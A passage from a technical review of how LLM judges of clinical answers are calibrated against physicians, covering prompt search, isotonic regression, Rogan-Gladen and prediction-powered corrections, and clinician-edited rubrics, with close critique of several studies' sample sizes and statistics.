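L_k(g) = (1/3) Σ_r (1/n_k) Σ_d |ŷ_d,r(g) − y_d|

Here y_d is a physician's score for item d, ŷ_d,r(g) is the judge's score for that item in run r, and n_k is the number of training ratings for the criterion. The formula is the MAE on the training ratings, averaged over three runs of the judge. The search went as follows:

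1. It started with two instructions for the criterion.
2. The judge graded the training items three times under each instruction, which gave each one an error score.
3. GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that did the judging, wrote a variant of an existing instruction.
4. The judge graded the training items under the variant. The program kept promising instructions in an archive designed to preserve different kinds of solution, so that the search would not settle too early on one idea.
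5. After 25 variants, the program selected the instruction with the lowest error.

The team then reran the selected instructions with new random seeds on both the training and validation cases. The new seeds remove any luck due to the judge's randomness, but not luck due to the choice of training cases, which only the validation cases can reveal.

The table gives the MAE on the 0–3 scale before and after the search, which started from the better of the two initial instructions. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

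| Criterion | Training MAE | Validation MAE | Validation ratings (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual grounding | 1.05 → 0.63 | 1.22 → 0.63 | 9 |
| Problem prioritisation | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.70 | 9 |
| Data use | 0.80 → 0.67 | 0.78 → 0.67 | 6 |
| Reasoning coherence | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 9 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.89 → 0.59 | 0.72 → 0.56 | 6 |
| Final conclusion | 1.30 → 1.13 | 1.67 → 1.67 | 6 |
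| Management | 1.07 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.50 | 6 |
| Safety | 0.78 → 0.73 | 1.00 → 1.07 | 9 |
| Choice of specialists | 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 3 |
| Average | 0.86 → 0.70 | 0.90 → 0.78 | |

About three quarters of the average training gain carried over to the validation cases, but almost 90% of the net validation gain came from factual grounding and from management. On safety and the final conclusion, the search lowered the training error but not the validation error, which is consistent with overfitting.

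The gain in the table also overstates the benefit of the search, because the initial instructions made the judge worse. Its average validation error was 0.860 with no extra instruction and 0.903 with the initial instructions. The search lowered the error to 0.780, which is 9.3% below the error with no extra instruction. About a third of the gain in the table only reversed the damage from the initial instructions. The paper doesn't break down the no-instruction error by criterion, so the true gain on factual grounding or management could be smaller or larger than the table suggests.

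### How many ratings lie behind these figures?

The paper doesn't give the number of physician ratings per criterion, but the printed errors allow an estimate. Every score is a whole number, so the total error is too. If there were nine ratings, three runs would make 27 comparisons, and the average error would be a multiple of 1/27. The validation errors for factual grounding, printed as 1.2222 and 0.6296, match 33/27 and 17/27 to four decimal places.

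All the other validation errors, along with their standard deviations, fit nine, six or three ratings in the same way. The training errors fit 27, 18 or nine. These counts also match the study design: the judge scored some criteria on three parts of each report, others on two, and the choice of specialists once. Most likely, the validation figures rest on three physician assessments and the training figures on nine, although the team had reserved 30 cases for validation and 80 for training. The design called for ratings from three specialties per case, so the three validation assessments could all concern a single patient. Larger samples are possible only if all the errors happened to fit these smaller counts as well. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge a "limited physician-rated sample".

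With so few ratings, some of the changes in the table mean very little. The total error on safety, the criterion where improvement matters most, rose from 27 points to 29 over 27 comparisons, which is not evidence that the judge got either better or worse. The drop in total error on factual grounding, from 33 points to 17, is harder to attribute to chance, but it is still based on nine ratings from perhaps one to three patients.

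### Did the judge beat a constant guess?

An MAE of 0.78 is meaningful only relative to a baseline, and the simplest baseline is a judge that gives every answer the same score. If physicians gave a 3 to 40% of answers, a 2 to another 40%, a 1 to 15% and a 0 to 5%, a judge that always answered 2 would have an MAE of 0.65, which is better than the tuned judge's 0.78.

Bokov and colleagues write that they compared their instructions with a baseline that always guesses the median physician score in the training set, but they don't report the result. For most criteria, it is therefore unknown whether the judge did better than this baseline.

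For the final conclusion, the tuned judge's MAE was 1.67, whereas giving every report a 1.5 would guarantee an MAE of 1.5 or less, because scores range from 0 to 3. Some of the judge's error may come from missing scores, because the reported errors include a penalty that the paper doesn't define, presumably for runs in which the judge returned no number. In the later comparison of models, the judge declined to score this criterion for about 10% of the final reports, far more often than any other criterion. Even so, the search didn't bring the judge closer to physicians on this criterion. It combines clarity, agreement with the published diagnosis, use of evidence and expression of uncertainty in one score, so a physician and a judge can easily weigh the parts differently.

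The paper doesn't report how closely the physicians agreed with one another, which would be another useful comparison. An error of 0.78 is close to the best one could expect if two physicians typically differ by 0.7 points on a criterion, but it is poor if they differ by 0.3.

### The 190 held-out cases do not test the judge

The 190 held-out cases did not influence the judge's instructions, but no physician rated the reports on them. They therefore test the eight AI models that wrote the reports, and only the small validation set tests the tuned judge.

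The reports in the main comparison also differed from those in the calibration set. A single system combining four of the highest-ranked open models available in July 2026 wrote all the calibration reports. The reports for the 190 cases in the main comparison came from eight separate models, only two of which were part of that system. One of the eight was GPT-OSS-120B, the model used as the judge, so it also graded its own reports. The search used only structured reports, while half of the reports in the main comparison were free-form. The calibration set had no reports from weaker models, so it may have contained few of the failures that such models produce.

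The model ranking still has some value. Random errors largely cancel out over 190 cases, and a judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't change their order. GPT-5.6-Sol came first in all four comparisons, which random error alone would be unlikely to produce.

Claims about the models' strengths and weaknesses need more caution. Bokov and colleagues report that the models reason well but struggle to turn their reasoning into a sound final conclusion, with safety as the next weakest area. In validation, the judge's scores differed most from physicians' on these two criteria. The judge gave a 0 or a 1 to 62.8% of the final conclusions it scored. The models may write poor conclusions, or the judge may mark down conclusions that physicians would accept. Physician ratings of even a few dozen of the 190 cases would help to tell which.

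A lower error also doesn't guarantee that an instruction still describes its criterion. Bokov and colleagues list "semantic drift" as a limitation, because the text of several evolved instructions had moved away from what the criterion was supposed to measure. A safety instruction might, for example, end up rewarding long lists of follow-up tests because the three or four safest reports in the training set happened to contain them. The MAE would fall, but a physician who read the instruction would object to it. Reading the selected instructions takes little effort and can reveal drift that the error figures don't show.

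### GEPA: a search that lowered agreement

Buckley and colleagues tried a general-purpose prompt optimiser called GEPA on Qwen3-32B, an open model. GEPA also proposes new prompts and keeps those that score well. For each answer, it tried to maximise

1 − |judge's score − physician's score| / maximum score

This is the same goal as in AI Consilium, since maximising this quantity means minimising the absolute error. GEPA tried up to 15 candidate prompts per task and kept the one that did best on validation cases. The researchers then tested that prompt on cases the search had not used.

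GEPA gave no consistent improvement across the five GRAND-ROUNDS tasks. On the management cases, it lowered the agreement rate from 72% to 63%.

GEPA had only two of the five management cases to learn from, because the researchers kept three for testing. It used one case to develop prompts and the other to choose among them. Physicians had scored many responses to each, but there was no particular reason to expect a prompt that suited those two patients to suit the other three. Each management question also has its own rubric, so a lesson from one case could easily be wrong for another.

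The choice of metric may have contributed. GEPA was set to reduce the size of the error, but the study measured its success by the agreement rate on case totals. A prompt can reduce the average error and still push more totals outside the 10% margin if the remaining errors are all in the same direction. The study reports only the agreement rate for GEPA, so it is unclear whether the prompt also failed to reduce the size of the error.

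The nine-point fall is also uncertain. It amounts to about 23 of the 258 responses. If each of the three test cases supplied a third of the responses, a 27-point drop on one case would account for all of it. The result is good evidence that prompt search can fail when it has two patients to learn from, but much weaker evidence about prompt search with 50 patients.

The labels did contain useful information, since the same model's agreement rate rose to 80% when Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same two management cases. Prompt search could use only part of the labels because it had to hold back one of the two cases to choose the best prompt. It also had to express what it learned in words, and an instruction such as "be slightly less strict" only vaguely tells a model to add half a point.

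## Can a judge's scores be corrected without changing the judge?

Correcting a judge's scores afterwards takes less work than any other use of a calibration set, because it needs no training and no search for better instructions. It works well for averages, such as a harsh judge's mean score or pass rate. However, it can't show which individual verdicts are wrong, and it can mislead when the judge makes different errors on a new model's answers than on the calibration set.

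### Isotonic regression

The simplest correction adds the same amount to every score, but a judge may be too harsh on mediocre answers and about right on excellent ones. Isotonic regression allows for this by choosing a separate corrected score for each score the judge can give. The only restriction is that the corrected score never falls as the judge's score rises. If s_i is the judge's score for answer i and y_i is the panel's, the method finds the function f that minimises

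Σ_i (y_i − f(s_i))², with f(1) ≤ f(2) ≤ … ≤ f(5)

Suppose the answers that the judge scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have average panel scores of 2.0, 3.1, 2.9, 4.2 and 4.7. The averages for 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the method pools them. If the two groups are equally large, both get 3.0, and the corrected scores are 2.0, 3.0, 3.0, 4.2 and 4.7. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that the average corrected score on the calibration answers then equals the panel's average.

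This correction can create ties, but it can't reverse the order of two answers. If the judge scored a dangerous answer above a safe one, the dangerous answer still scores at least as high afterwards. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 correction methods on five data sets outside medicine. Fourteen brought the judges' scores significantly closer to human scores, but the median rank correlation was 0.49 both before and after. (Rank correlation measures how similarly two graders order the answers: 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.)

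A correction can improve the ranking of answers if it uses more than the judge's score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* also used answer length, because judges often favour long answers whatever their quality. Two answers that both got a 4 can then receive different corrected scores, and this improved the ranking.

### The LLM Jury

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, tested isotonic regression on a jury made up of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The study used 300 cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg. For each case, two specialists agreed on a diagnosis and then scored one written by an LLM, from 1 to 5, on four aspects. The specialists also scored 30 diagnoses by the hospital's own doctors. The jury models scored the same 330 diagnoses, using the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning as a reference but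 without seeing the patient's record. The jury's score was the average of the three models' scores.

The jury ranked the diagnoses much as the panels did, but its scores were about one point too low. The researchers fitted a separate correction for each model and each aspect. They split the 330 diagnoses into five parts and tested the corrections on each part after fitting them on the other four. Splitting by case matters less here than in a prompt search, because a function of a single score can't encode a patient's details. The test doesn't show whether the corrections would work for other physicians, because the same panels supplied all the physician scores.

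The table reports root mean squared error (RMSE), which resembles MAE but gives large errors more weight. The fourth column gives the estimated RMSE if the researchers had added the average shortfall to every score.

| Aspect | Average shortfall before | RMSE before → after | RMSE with a constant added | Rank correlation | Weighted κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | 0.89 | 1.37 → 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.54 |
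| Differential diagnosis | 1.27 | 1.72 → 1.14 | 1.16 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.22 → 0.39 |
| Clinical reasoning | 1.00 | 1.51 → 1.05 | 1.13 | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.40 → 0.50 |
| Patient safety | 0.93 | 1.67 → 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.33 → 0.36 |

The correction removed the average shortfall and cut the RMSE by a fifth to a third. Adding a constant to every score would have achieved more than 80% of that reduction. Most of the remaining error is disagreement about particular diagnoses, which no function of the jury's score can remove. On safety, the remaining error is 1.33 points on a five-point scale. Because the correlation is about 0.5, this is only around 14% lower than the error from giving every diagnosis the panel's average score.

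Agreement can also fall. The weighted κ of o3, the least harsh of the three models, dropped on three of the four aspects (for diagnosis, from 0.54 to 0.46), although none of the drops was statistically significant. One likely cause is that isotonic regression pulls scores towards the middle. When a judge is noisy, a very low score is partly bad luck, so the best guess at the panel's score is less extreme. Weighted κ rewards a judge for matching the panel's spread as well as its average. With the usual quadratic weights, it is roughly

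κ ≈ 2·r·s_J·s_P / (s_J² + s_P² + d²)

Here r is the correlation between judge and panel, s_J and s_P are the standard deviations of their scores, and d is the average gap between those scores. Suppose r is 0.6 and both standard deviations are 1.2. If the judge is one point too harsh, κ is 0.45. The correction closes the gap but shrinks the judge's standard deviation to 0.72, and κ rises to 0.53. If the judge is only 0.3 points too harsh, κ starts at 0.58 and the same correction lowers it to 0.53.

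Quantile matching, the method that ranked first in Subasic and colleagues' comparison, avoids this shrinkage. It maps the judge's top tenth of scores to the panel's top tenth, and so on down the scale. But it would give even a judge that scored at random the same distribution of scores as the panel, so a matching distribution is not evidence of agreement. The comparison also suggests that corrections need few labels. With 200 examples, the error was typically 5% to 6% above the lowest reached with any amount of data, and with 100 it was about 9% above. No method worked well on the one data set where each question had its own rubric, as in the Grey Matters task of GRAND-ROUNDS.

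A second set of physicians re-scored 30 of the Johannesburg diagnoses. The corrected jury's scores were closer than theirs to the original panels' scores, with a lower RMSE on all four aspects. Rouillard and colleagues conclude that the jury matches or outperforms human re-scorers. But the correction had used hundreds of the original panels' scores to fit the jury to their standard, and the second physicians had no such calibration.

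### From 330 diagnoses to 3,334

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) then refitted the corrections on all 330 diagnoses and applied them to the main evaluation, which covered 3,334 diagnoses (3,034 from ten LLMs and 300 from the hospital's doctors). They report that the gap between the best and worst scores fell from 29% to 13%, and explain that the correction raises every score but no score can exceed 5.

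The correction's pull towards the middle probably contributes as well. It suits single diagnoses better than averages. A model's average over 300 diagnoses contains little of the judge's random error, but the correction shrinks it as if it contained much more. The true differences between models may therefore be larger than 13%.

Four of the ten models, including the top-ranked GPT-5.1, had no diagnoses in the calibration set. The correction replaces a jury score of 3 with the panel's average score for calibration diagnoses that the jury also scored 3. If newer models write better diagnoses, more of their 3s may be good diagnoses that the jury marked harshly, and their corrected scores would be too low.

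Raising scores also affects the grades of dangerous diagnoses. Among diagnoses that the panels scored 1 or 2 for safety, the jury's uncorrected score was at least three points higher in only 4.2% of cases. The correction adds almost a point to the average safety score, so that rate may not hold for corrected scores.

### Correcting a pass rate: the Rogan-Gladen estimator

For pass/fail verdicts, the Rogan-Gladen estimator corrects the overall pass rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

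The estimator needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails. The judge's passes consist of good answers it rightly passed and bad ones it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

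Suppose a judge passes 80% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The true share of good answers is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. In a set of 1,000 answers, 727 would be good and 273 bad, and the judge would pass 691 of the good ones and 109 of the bad ones. The formula corrects the overall rate, but it doesn't show which 109 of the 800 passed answers are bad.

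The corrected pass rate is only as reliable as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the developer measured specificity on 25 bad answers and the judge caught 15, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 0.41 to 0.77. The corrected pass rate could then be anywhere from about 58% to 79%, before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity. Errors in the observed rate also grow when divided by the denominator. With a denominator of 0.55, an error of one point becomes 1.8 points in the corrected rate. The closer the judge is to chance, the closer the denominator is to zero and the larger the error becomes.

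Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n judged answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ and q₁ are specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. Grading more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on physicians' labels. For the judge in the example, the paper's rule for dividing 100 labels assigns about 40 to bad answers and 60 to good ones, whereas a random sample would contain about 27 bad answers.

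The formula also shows that correcting a judge's scores can be worse than not using the judge at all. With 100 randomly chosen answers labelled by physicians and an unlimited number graded by the example judge, the corrected pass rate has a standard error of about 5.8 points, compared with 4.5 points for the physicians' own pass rate on those 100 answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected rate to be more precise than the physicians' own. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough.

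The main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen estimator is that one set of labels can be used for many models, even if the models differ in their proportion of good answers. The judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same for every model.

### Med-HEAL: a correction based on 13 wrong answers

In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) used the estimator to compare five small open models on 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. To measure GPT-4o's error rates, the researchers had three medical students label 100 answers from one of the models, BioMistral-7B, and took the majority vote as the gold standard. The students' initial agreement was low (κ = 0.287), mainly because a first-year student was stricter than the two who had completed their core clinical rotations. GPT-4o passed 83 of the 87 answers that the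 majority accepted and failed 11 of the 13 that the majority rejected, which gives a sensitivity of 0.954 and a specificity of 0.846.

With these rates, the correction lowered BioMistral's accuracy from 53.8% to 48.1%, left DeepSeek-R1-8B at 76.9% and raised Qwen3-8B from 92.4% to 96.3%. A specificity measured on 13 answers has an interval of about 0.58 to 0.96, so BioMistral's corrected accuracy could be anywhere from 22% to 54%. If the sensitivity were 0.89, the low end of its interval, Qwen3-8B's corrected accuracy would be 105%, which is impossible. The paper's margin of ±5.0 points for BioMistral appears to reflect only the variation between subsets of questions. By contrast, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, redrew the judge's error rates 10,000 times so that its intervals would include the uncertainty in those rates.

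The figures also conflict by more than sampling error can explain. The students' majority accepted 87 of the 100 BioMistral answers, so if the sample was representative, the model's accuracy should be near 87%, not 48%. GPT-4o passed 85 of the same 100 answers but only 63.8% of BioMistral's answers when the team built its data set. Either the sample was unrepresentative or GPT-4o graded it differently, and in both cases the measured error rates may not apply to the rest of the grading.

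Noisy labels are another problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if researchers treat imperfect human labels as the truth, the judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the labellers, not its accuracy. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge is perfect, and reviewers mislabel 10% of answers at random. The reviewers accept 740 answers, 720 of which the judge passes, and reject 260, 180 of which it fails, so its specificity appears to be 0.69. The correction then changes the judge's pass rate from the correct 80% to 74%, the reviewers' own pass rate.

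Researchers can undo this distortion if they know how often the reviewers err and if, for answers of the same true quality, the judge's errors are unrelated to the reviewers'. Med-HEAL doesn't establish either condition. The second is doubtful in medicine generally, because the judge and the reviewers can both mistake a plausible wrong answer for a correct one. Such shared errors make a judge look more accurate than it is.

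### When the graded model changes

Med-HEAL measured GPT-4o's error rates as a judge on BioMistral's answers, then applied them to four other models. This is valid only if GPT-4o is equally good at spotting all five models' mistakes, but a stronger model may make subtler ones. Suppose the example judge, with its specificity of 0.60, again passes 80% of a new model's answers. If it catches only 40% of this model's bad answers, the true pass rate is 0.20 / 0.35, or 57%, while the old correction still gives 73%.

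*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how a comparison can be distorted when a judge's error rates differ between models. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma: its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Measuring the rates separately for each model produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

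An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the physicians' labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = physicians' rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

If physicians pass 70% of the labelled answers, and the judge passes 78% of those and 80% of all answers, a λ of 0.5 gives an estimate of 71%. A common version chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight and the estimate relies mostly on the physicians' labels. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this version more precise than Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts. In the biology comparison, this version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true margin.

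Prediction-powered inference generally needs new physician labels for every model under test. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this only if the judge's error rates are stable across models, and checking that also requires labels for each model. Fiedler recommends making this check before sharing a calibration set between models. Even a small measured difference in error rates doesn't guarantee a correct comparison. On mathematics questions, the measured difference was small and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

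## What do clinicians' edits add?

A score shows how good a physician thinks an answer is. An edit also shows what is wrong with the answer and what the physician would put in its place. If a physician gives the ibuprofen answer a 0 for safety, the developer has to guess why unless the physician also crosses out the dose and writes "avoid ibuprofen while you take warfarin". There is still little evidence that edits make a judge agree more with physicians, mainly because studies that collected edits to rubrics did not compare the judge's agreement before and after.

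The effect of an edit depends on what the clinician edits. Rewording a criterion changes the judge's instructions. Correcting a label changes the data that developers use to tune or test the judge. Rewriting an AI system's draft changes neither, so a developer has to infer from the rewrite what makes an answer good or bad.

### Editing rubrics in CLR-voyance

The most detailed record of physicians editing rubrics comes from *CLR-voyance*, a May 2026 study led by researchers at ASUS. It tests how well models reason about hospital patients partway through a stay. The researchers took records of completed stays, cut each one near the middle, and gave the model under test only the earlier part. Another model received the whole record, including what the care team did next, and used it to write a question, a reference answer and a rubric for that case. Each rubric criterion is a pass/fail statement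 worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe or distracting content.

Four physicians worked on these cases in three rounds. Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewed cases the researchers had found with search terms such as "spine", and two family-medicine physicians reviewed cases found with terms such as "obesity". They first compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, partly to get used to the models' typical errors. They then edited the rubrics. They had to mark every criterion as suitable or not suitable, and could reword, add or reorder criteria. Finally, they graded an answer with the rubric they had edited. The software hid this answer during editing so that it wouldn't influence the rubric, but physicians could return to editing after seeing it.

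The physicians completed 230 case reviews, covering 101 patients.

| | Spine cases | Obesity cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case reviews | 103 | 127 |
| Criteria reviewed | 1,136 | 1,360 |
| Marked suitable | 83.1% | 94.0% |
| Reworded | 3.4% | 0% |
| Added, relative to the model's own criteria | 2.7% | 0% |

The researchers interpret the contrast as a difference between specialties, but one surgeon made 33 of the surgeons' 38 rewordings and all 30 of their additions. With only two physicians per specialty, the data can't separate a specialty's editing habits from one physician's.

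Eight of that surgeon's additions required a physical examination as the first step, and seven required the model to take recent surgery into account. These look like real gaps in the rubrics. But the answers under review met 25 of the 30 added criteria (83%), compared with 56% of all accuracy criteria on spine cases, the category the additions belonged to. The surgeon may have added some criteria after reading an answer that already met them, and the paper refers to the response that "prompted the addition". Such a criterion records something one answer did well, so it may do little to help find faults in others.

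### Does light editing mean the rubrics were good?

The family-medicine physicians reviewed 1,360 criteria without rewording or adding any. Either the model had written excellent rubrics for their cases or the physicians deferred to a draft that looked finished. The interface made it easy to defer, because accepting a criterion took one click, while improving it meant editing its text. Rejecting a whole question as clinically irrelevant required a written reason, and none of the four physicians rejected one in any of the 230 reviews.

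At least one of the family-medicine physicians is unlikely to have left rubrics unedited through inattention, because this physician wrote most of the study's 387 comments. The comments were about the answers, but some described preferences that the physician could have turned into criteria. The physician wanted the answer at the start rather than after several paragraphs, and thought that low-yield tests should be optional because hospitals have limited resources. Existing criteria on clear communication may have covered part of this, but the physician evidently had views about good answers that the editing round did not capture. An unedited rubric is therefore weak evidence that the physician had nothing to add.

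The physicians kept only 27 of the 71 criteria that carried negative points. They may have rejected the others because the instructions described each criterion as a fact or reasoning step that "must be present in the answer". A physician who followed this literally would reject a criterion such as "recommends a drug the patient is allergic to", so the rejections don't necessarily show that the physicians were willing to overrule the model. They matter for safety because the rubric relied on these criteria to penalise dangerous advice.

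The evidence on reordering is also hard to interpret. The researchers report that physicians rearranged the criteria almost universally, citing as evidence that 96% of rubrics for obesity cases ended up with an accuracy criterion first. But the model's own ordering also started with accuracy, so this figure would be much the same if nobody had moved anything. Reordering did not affect scores, because the physicians could not change the points.

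Researchers could test deference directly by planting faulty criteria in the rubrics and counting how many the physicians corrected. They could also test it by giving half of the physicians a drafted rubric and the other half a blank page, then comparing the results.

### Did the edits improve the judge?

*CLR-voyance* used physicians' edits to improve later rubrics. The prompt for the rubric-writing model contains a worked example for each of seven themes, such as emergency referrals, and the researchers updated these examples with edits from a calibration set. They also added physicians' verdicts to the judge's prompt as exemplars, but this changed the judge's agreement very little.

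The judge agreed with the physicians on 76.7% of verdicts, with a κ of 0.42, while the physicians' κ with one another was 0.70. The paper does not report the judge's agreement with physicians when it used unedited rubrics, so we cannot tell whether editing helped. Only 68 of about 2,500 criteria were reworded or added, so even if the judge had gone from wrong to right on all of them, overall agreement would have risen by less than three percentage points. Removing unsuitable criteria could have had a larger effect.

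The edits may have more effect through the examples in the rubric-writing prompt, since these can influence every later rubric. But nearly all the new wording came from one surgeon, who liked long lists of possible diagnoses and treatments because "missing something is medical negligence". The family-medicine physician who wanted shorter answers and fewer tests saw the same lists as a burden. Putting one physician's edits into a shared prompt could impose that physician's preferences on cases that colleagues would grade differently.

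### When clinicians write the rubrics themselves

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gave clinicians a larger role in a study of Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recordings of medical visits into updates to the patient's chart. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work and employed several of the researchers. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 visit segments, two per segment, each by a different clinician.

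For each segment, a clinician read three to five AI-written notes and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote weighted criteria, starting from either a blank page or a pre-filled rubric. An LLM judge scored both notes three times with the finished rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was higher than the highest score for the worst note. This checks whether the judge, using the clinician's criteria, ranks the two notes as the clinician did.

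Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics (53%) passed, and the researchers selected 1,646 of those for the benchmark. Clinicians often can't express a preference in a way that leads a judge to the same choice, at least on the first attempt. They found it especially hard to write criteria for emotional content and for who had said what. One reviewer said some of the required distinctions weren't meaningful.

Among the accepted rubrics, the best note typically outscored the worst by 83%, but a rubric was accepted only if it scored the best note higher, and the clinicians had both notes in front of them while writing. A better test is how the rubrics rank notes the clinicians had not seen. The researchers had the judge rank ten new notes per segment under each clinician's rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Across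 seven versions of Hyperscribe, the median tau ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. Ignoring ties, this means two clinicians' rubrics put about 69% to 79% of pairs in the same order. Some of that agreement comes from the design, because every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on avoiding repetition, and the median rubric had only five criteria.

Shah and colleagues also had o3, an OpenAI model, write a rubric for each segment. On the first four versions of Hyperscribe, these rubrics agreed less well with the clinicians' rubrics (0.34 to 0.44) than the clinicians' rubrics did with one another (0.47 to 0.57). On the last three versions, they agreed about as well or slightly better (0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 among the clinicians' rubrics). The researchers attribute the change to the notes improving so much that their scores bunched near the maximum, which makes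 any ranking less stable, and to the LLM's rubrics becoming better at matching clinicians' judgement.

The second reason is doubtful. The LLM wrote 823 rubrics, one per segment, so the rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed. The later notes may have differed in ways that the LLM's rubrics already covered, such as completeness. The researchers also did not apply their acceptance test to the LLM's rubrics, although they had the clinicians' choices of best and worst notes. Doing so would have shown more directly what clinician authorship adds.

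A clinician's rubric took 17.7 minutes on average to write and cost about $29.50, while one by the LLM cost about two cents. Reusing the clinicians' rubrics spreads out their cost. The study used each one to grade 70 notes, which brings the writing cost to about 42 cents per note, and grading a new version of the software adds no further writing cost. The paper doesn't compare rubrics that clinicians wrote from scratch with those they started from a pre-filled one, so it leaves open whether clinicians defer to the pre-filled content.

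### Repeated rounds of editing

An alternative to writing a new rubric for every case is a shared set of criteria that experts keep extending. *RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set for Google's personal health agents, which answer questions using data from sources such as wearable devices and blood tests. A panel reviewed about 4,000 real user queries over several rounds and built a tree of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. For each new query, a model selects the relevant branches, and the judge applies only the criteria on those branches.

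The paper expresses each round as

L_(t+1) = L_t ∪ argmin_ΔL [ Σ_q E(q, L_t ∪ ΔL) + |ΔL| ]

Here L_t is the set of criteria after round t, and ΔL is a set of possible additions. E(q, L) is the share of what matters for query q that the criteria in L can't check, and |ΔL| is the number of additions. The panel should therefore add a criterion only if it lowers the first term by more than it raises the second. Suppose a criterion on drug interactions would cover a tenth of what matters in each of 30 queries. It lowers the first term by 3 and raises the second by 1, so it is worth adding. A criterion that covers half of what matters in a single query lowers the first term by only 0.5, so it is not worth adding, even if that query is about a fatal overdose. Taken literally, the formula favors common needs over rare, dangerous ones. It also has no step for removing or rewording a criterion, although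 the panel itself may have done both.

The resulting judge agreed with a panel of experts at a κ of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an existing judge that scores answers against general principles. Agreement ranged from 0.657 on medical explanations to 1.000 on questions about the user's health data. The two judges differ in many ways, including the use of yes-or-no criteria and the selection of criteria for each query, so the comparison can't show how much the repeated editing contributed. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues would need to test the tree from an early round of editing against the final one.

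Physicians also had a smaller part in this than "expert-aligned" suggests. A panel of one physician and eight health researchers and engineers built the tree, and a panel of one physician and five other health experts tested it. The paper calls the two panels "mostly disjoint" and describes both physicians in nearly the same words, so they are probably the same person. If so, the only physician in the test was checking a rubric they had helped write. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of physicians and say a larger round of annotation is under way.

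An edited criterion helps only if the judge applies it. The model that selects criteria matched experts' selections with 80.6% accuracy, but the researchers warn that it may miss rare criteria that matter for safety.

### Estimating edits to drafts

Clinicians could supply far more edits to drafts than to rubrics, because they make them whenever they correct an AI-written reply or note. But a busy clinician may send a poor draft unchanged, a risk that *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* raises for messages to patients. The study avoids this problem by estimating the edits from replies that clinicians wrote without seeing the AI's draft.

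An LLM judge takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. If it finds some, the sentence counts as a match (M). If not, it counts as an expected addition (A). Whatever remains of the draft at the end counts as expected deletions (D). The score is

edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

Suppose a clinician's reply to the woman with the sore knee has four sentences. It tells her to avoid ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk with her warfarin, suggests acetaminophen, asks whether the knee is swollen, and tells her to call if the pain lasts more than two weeks. The AI's draft has three sentences, and only the one about two weeks matches. The clinician would have to add three sentences and delete two, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29. The score estimates the amount of editing, which can be a poor guide to danger because the missing warning about bleeding counts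 as much as the missing question about swelling.

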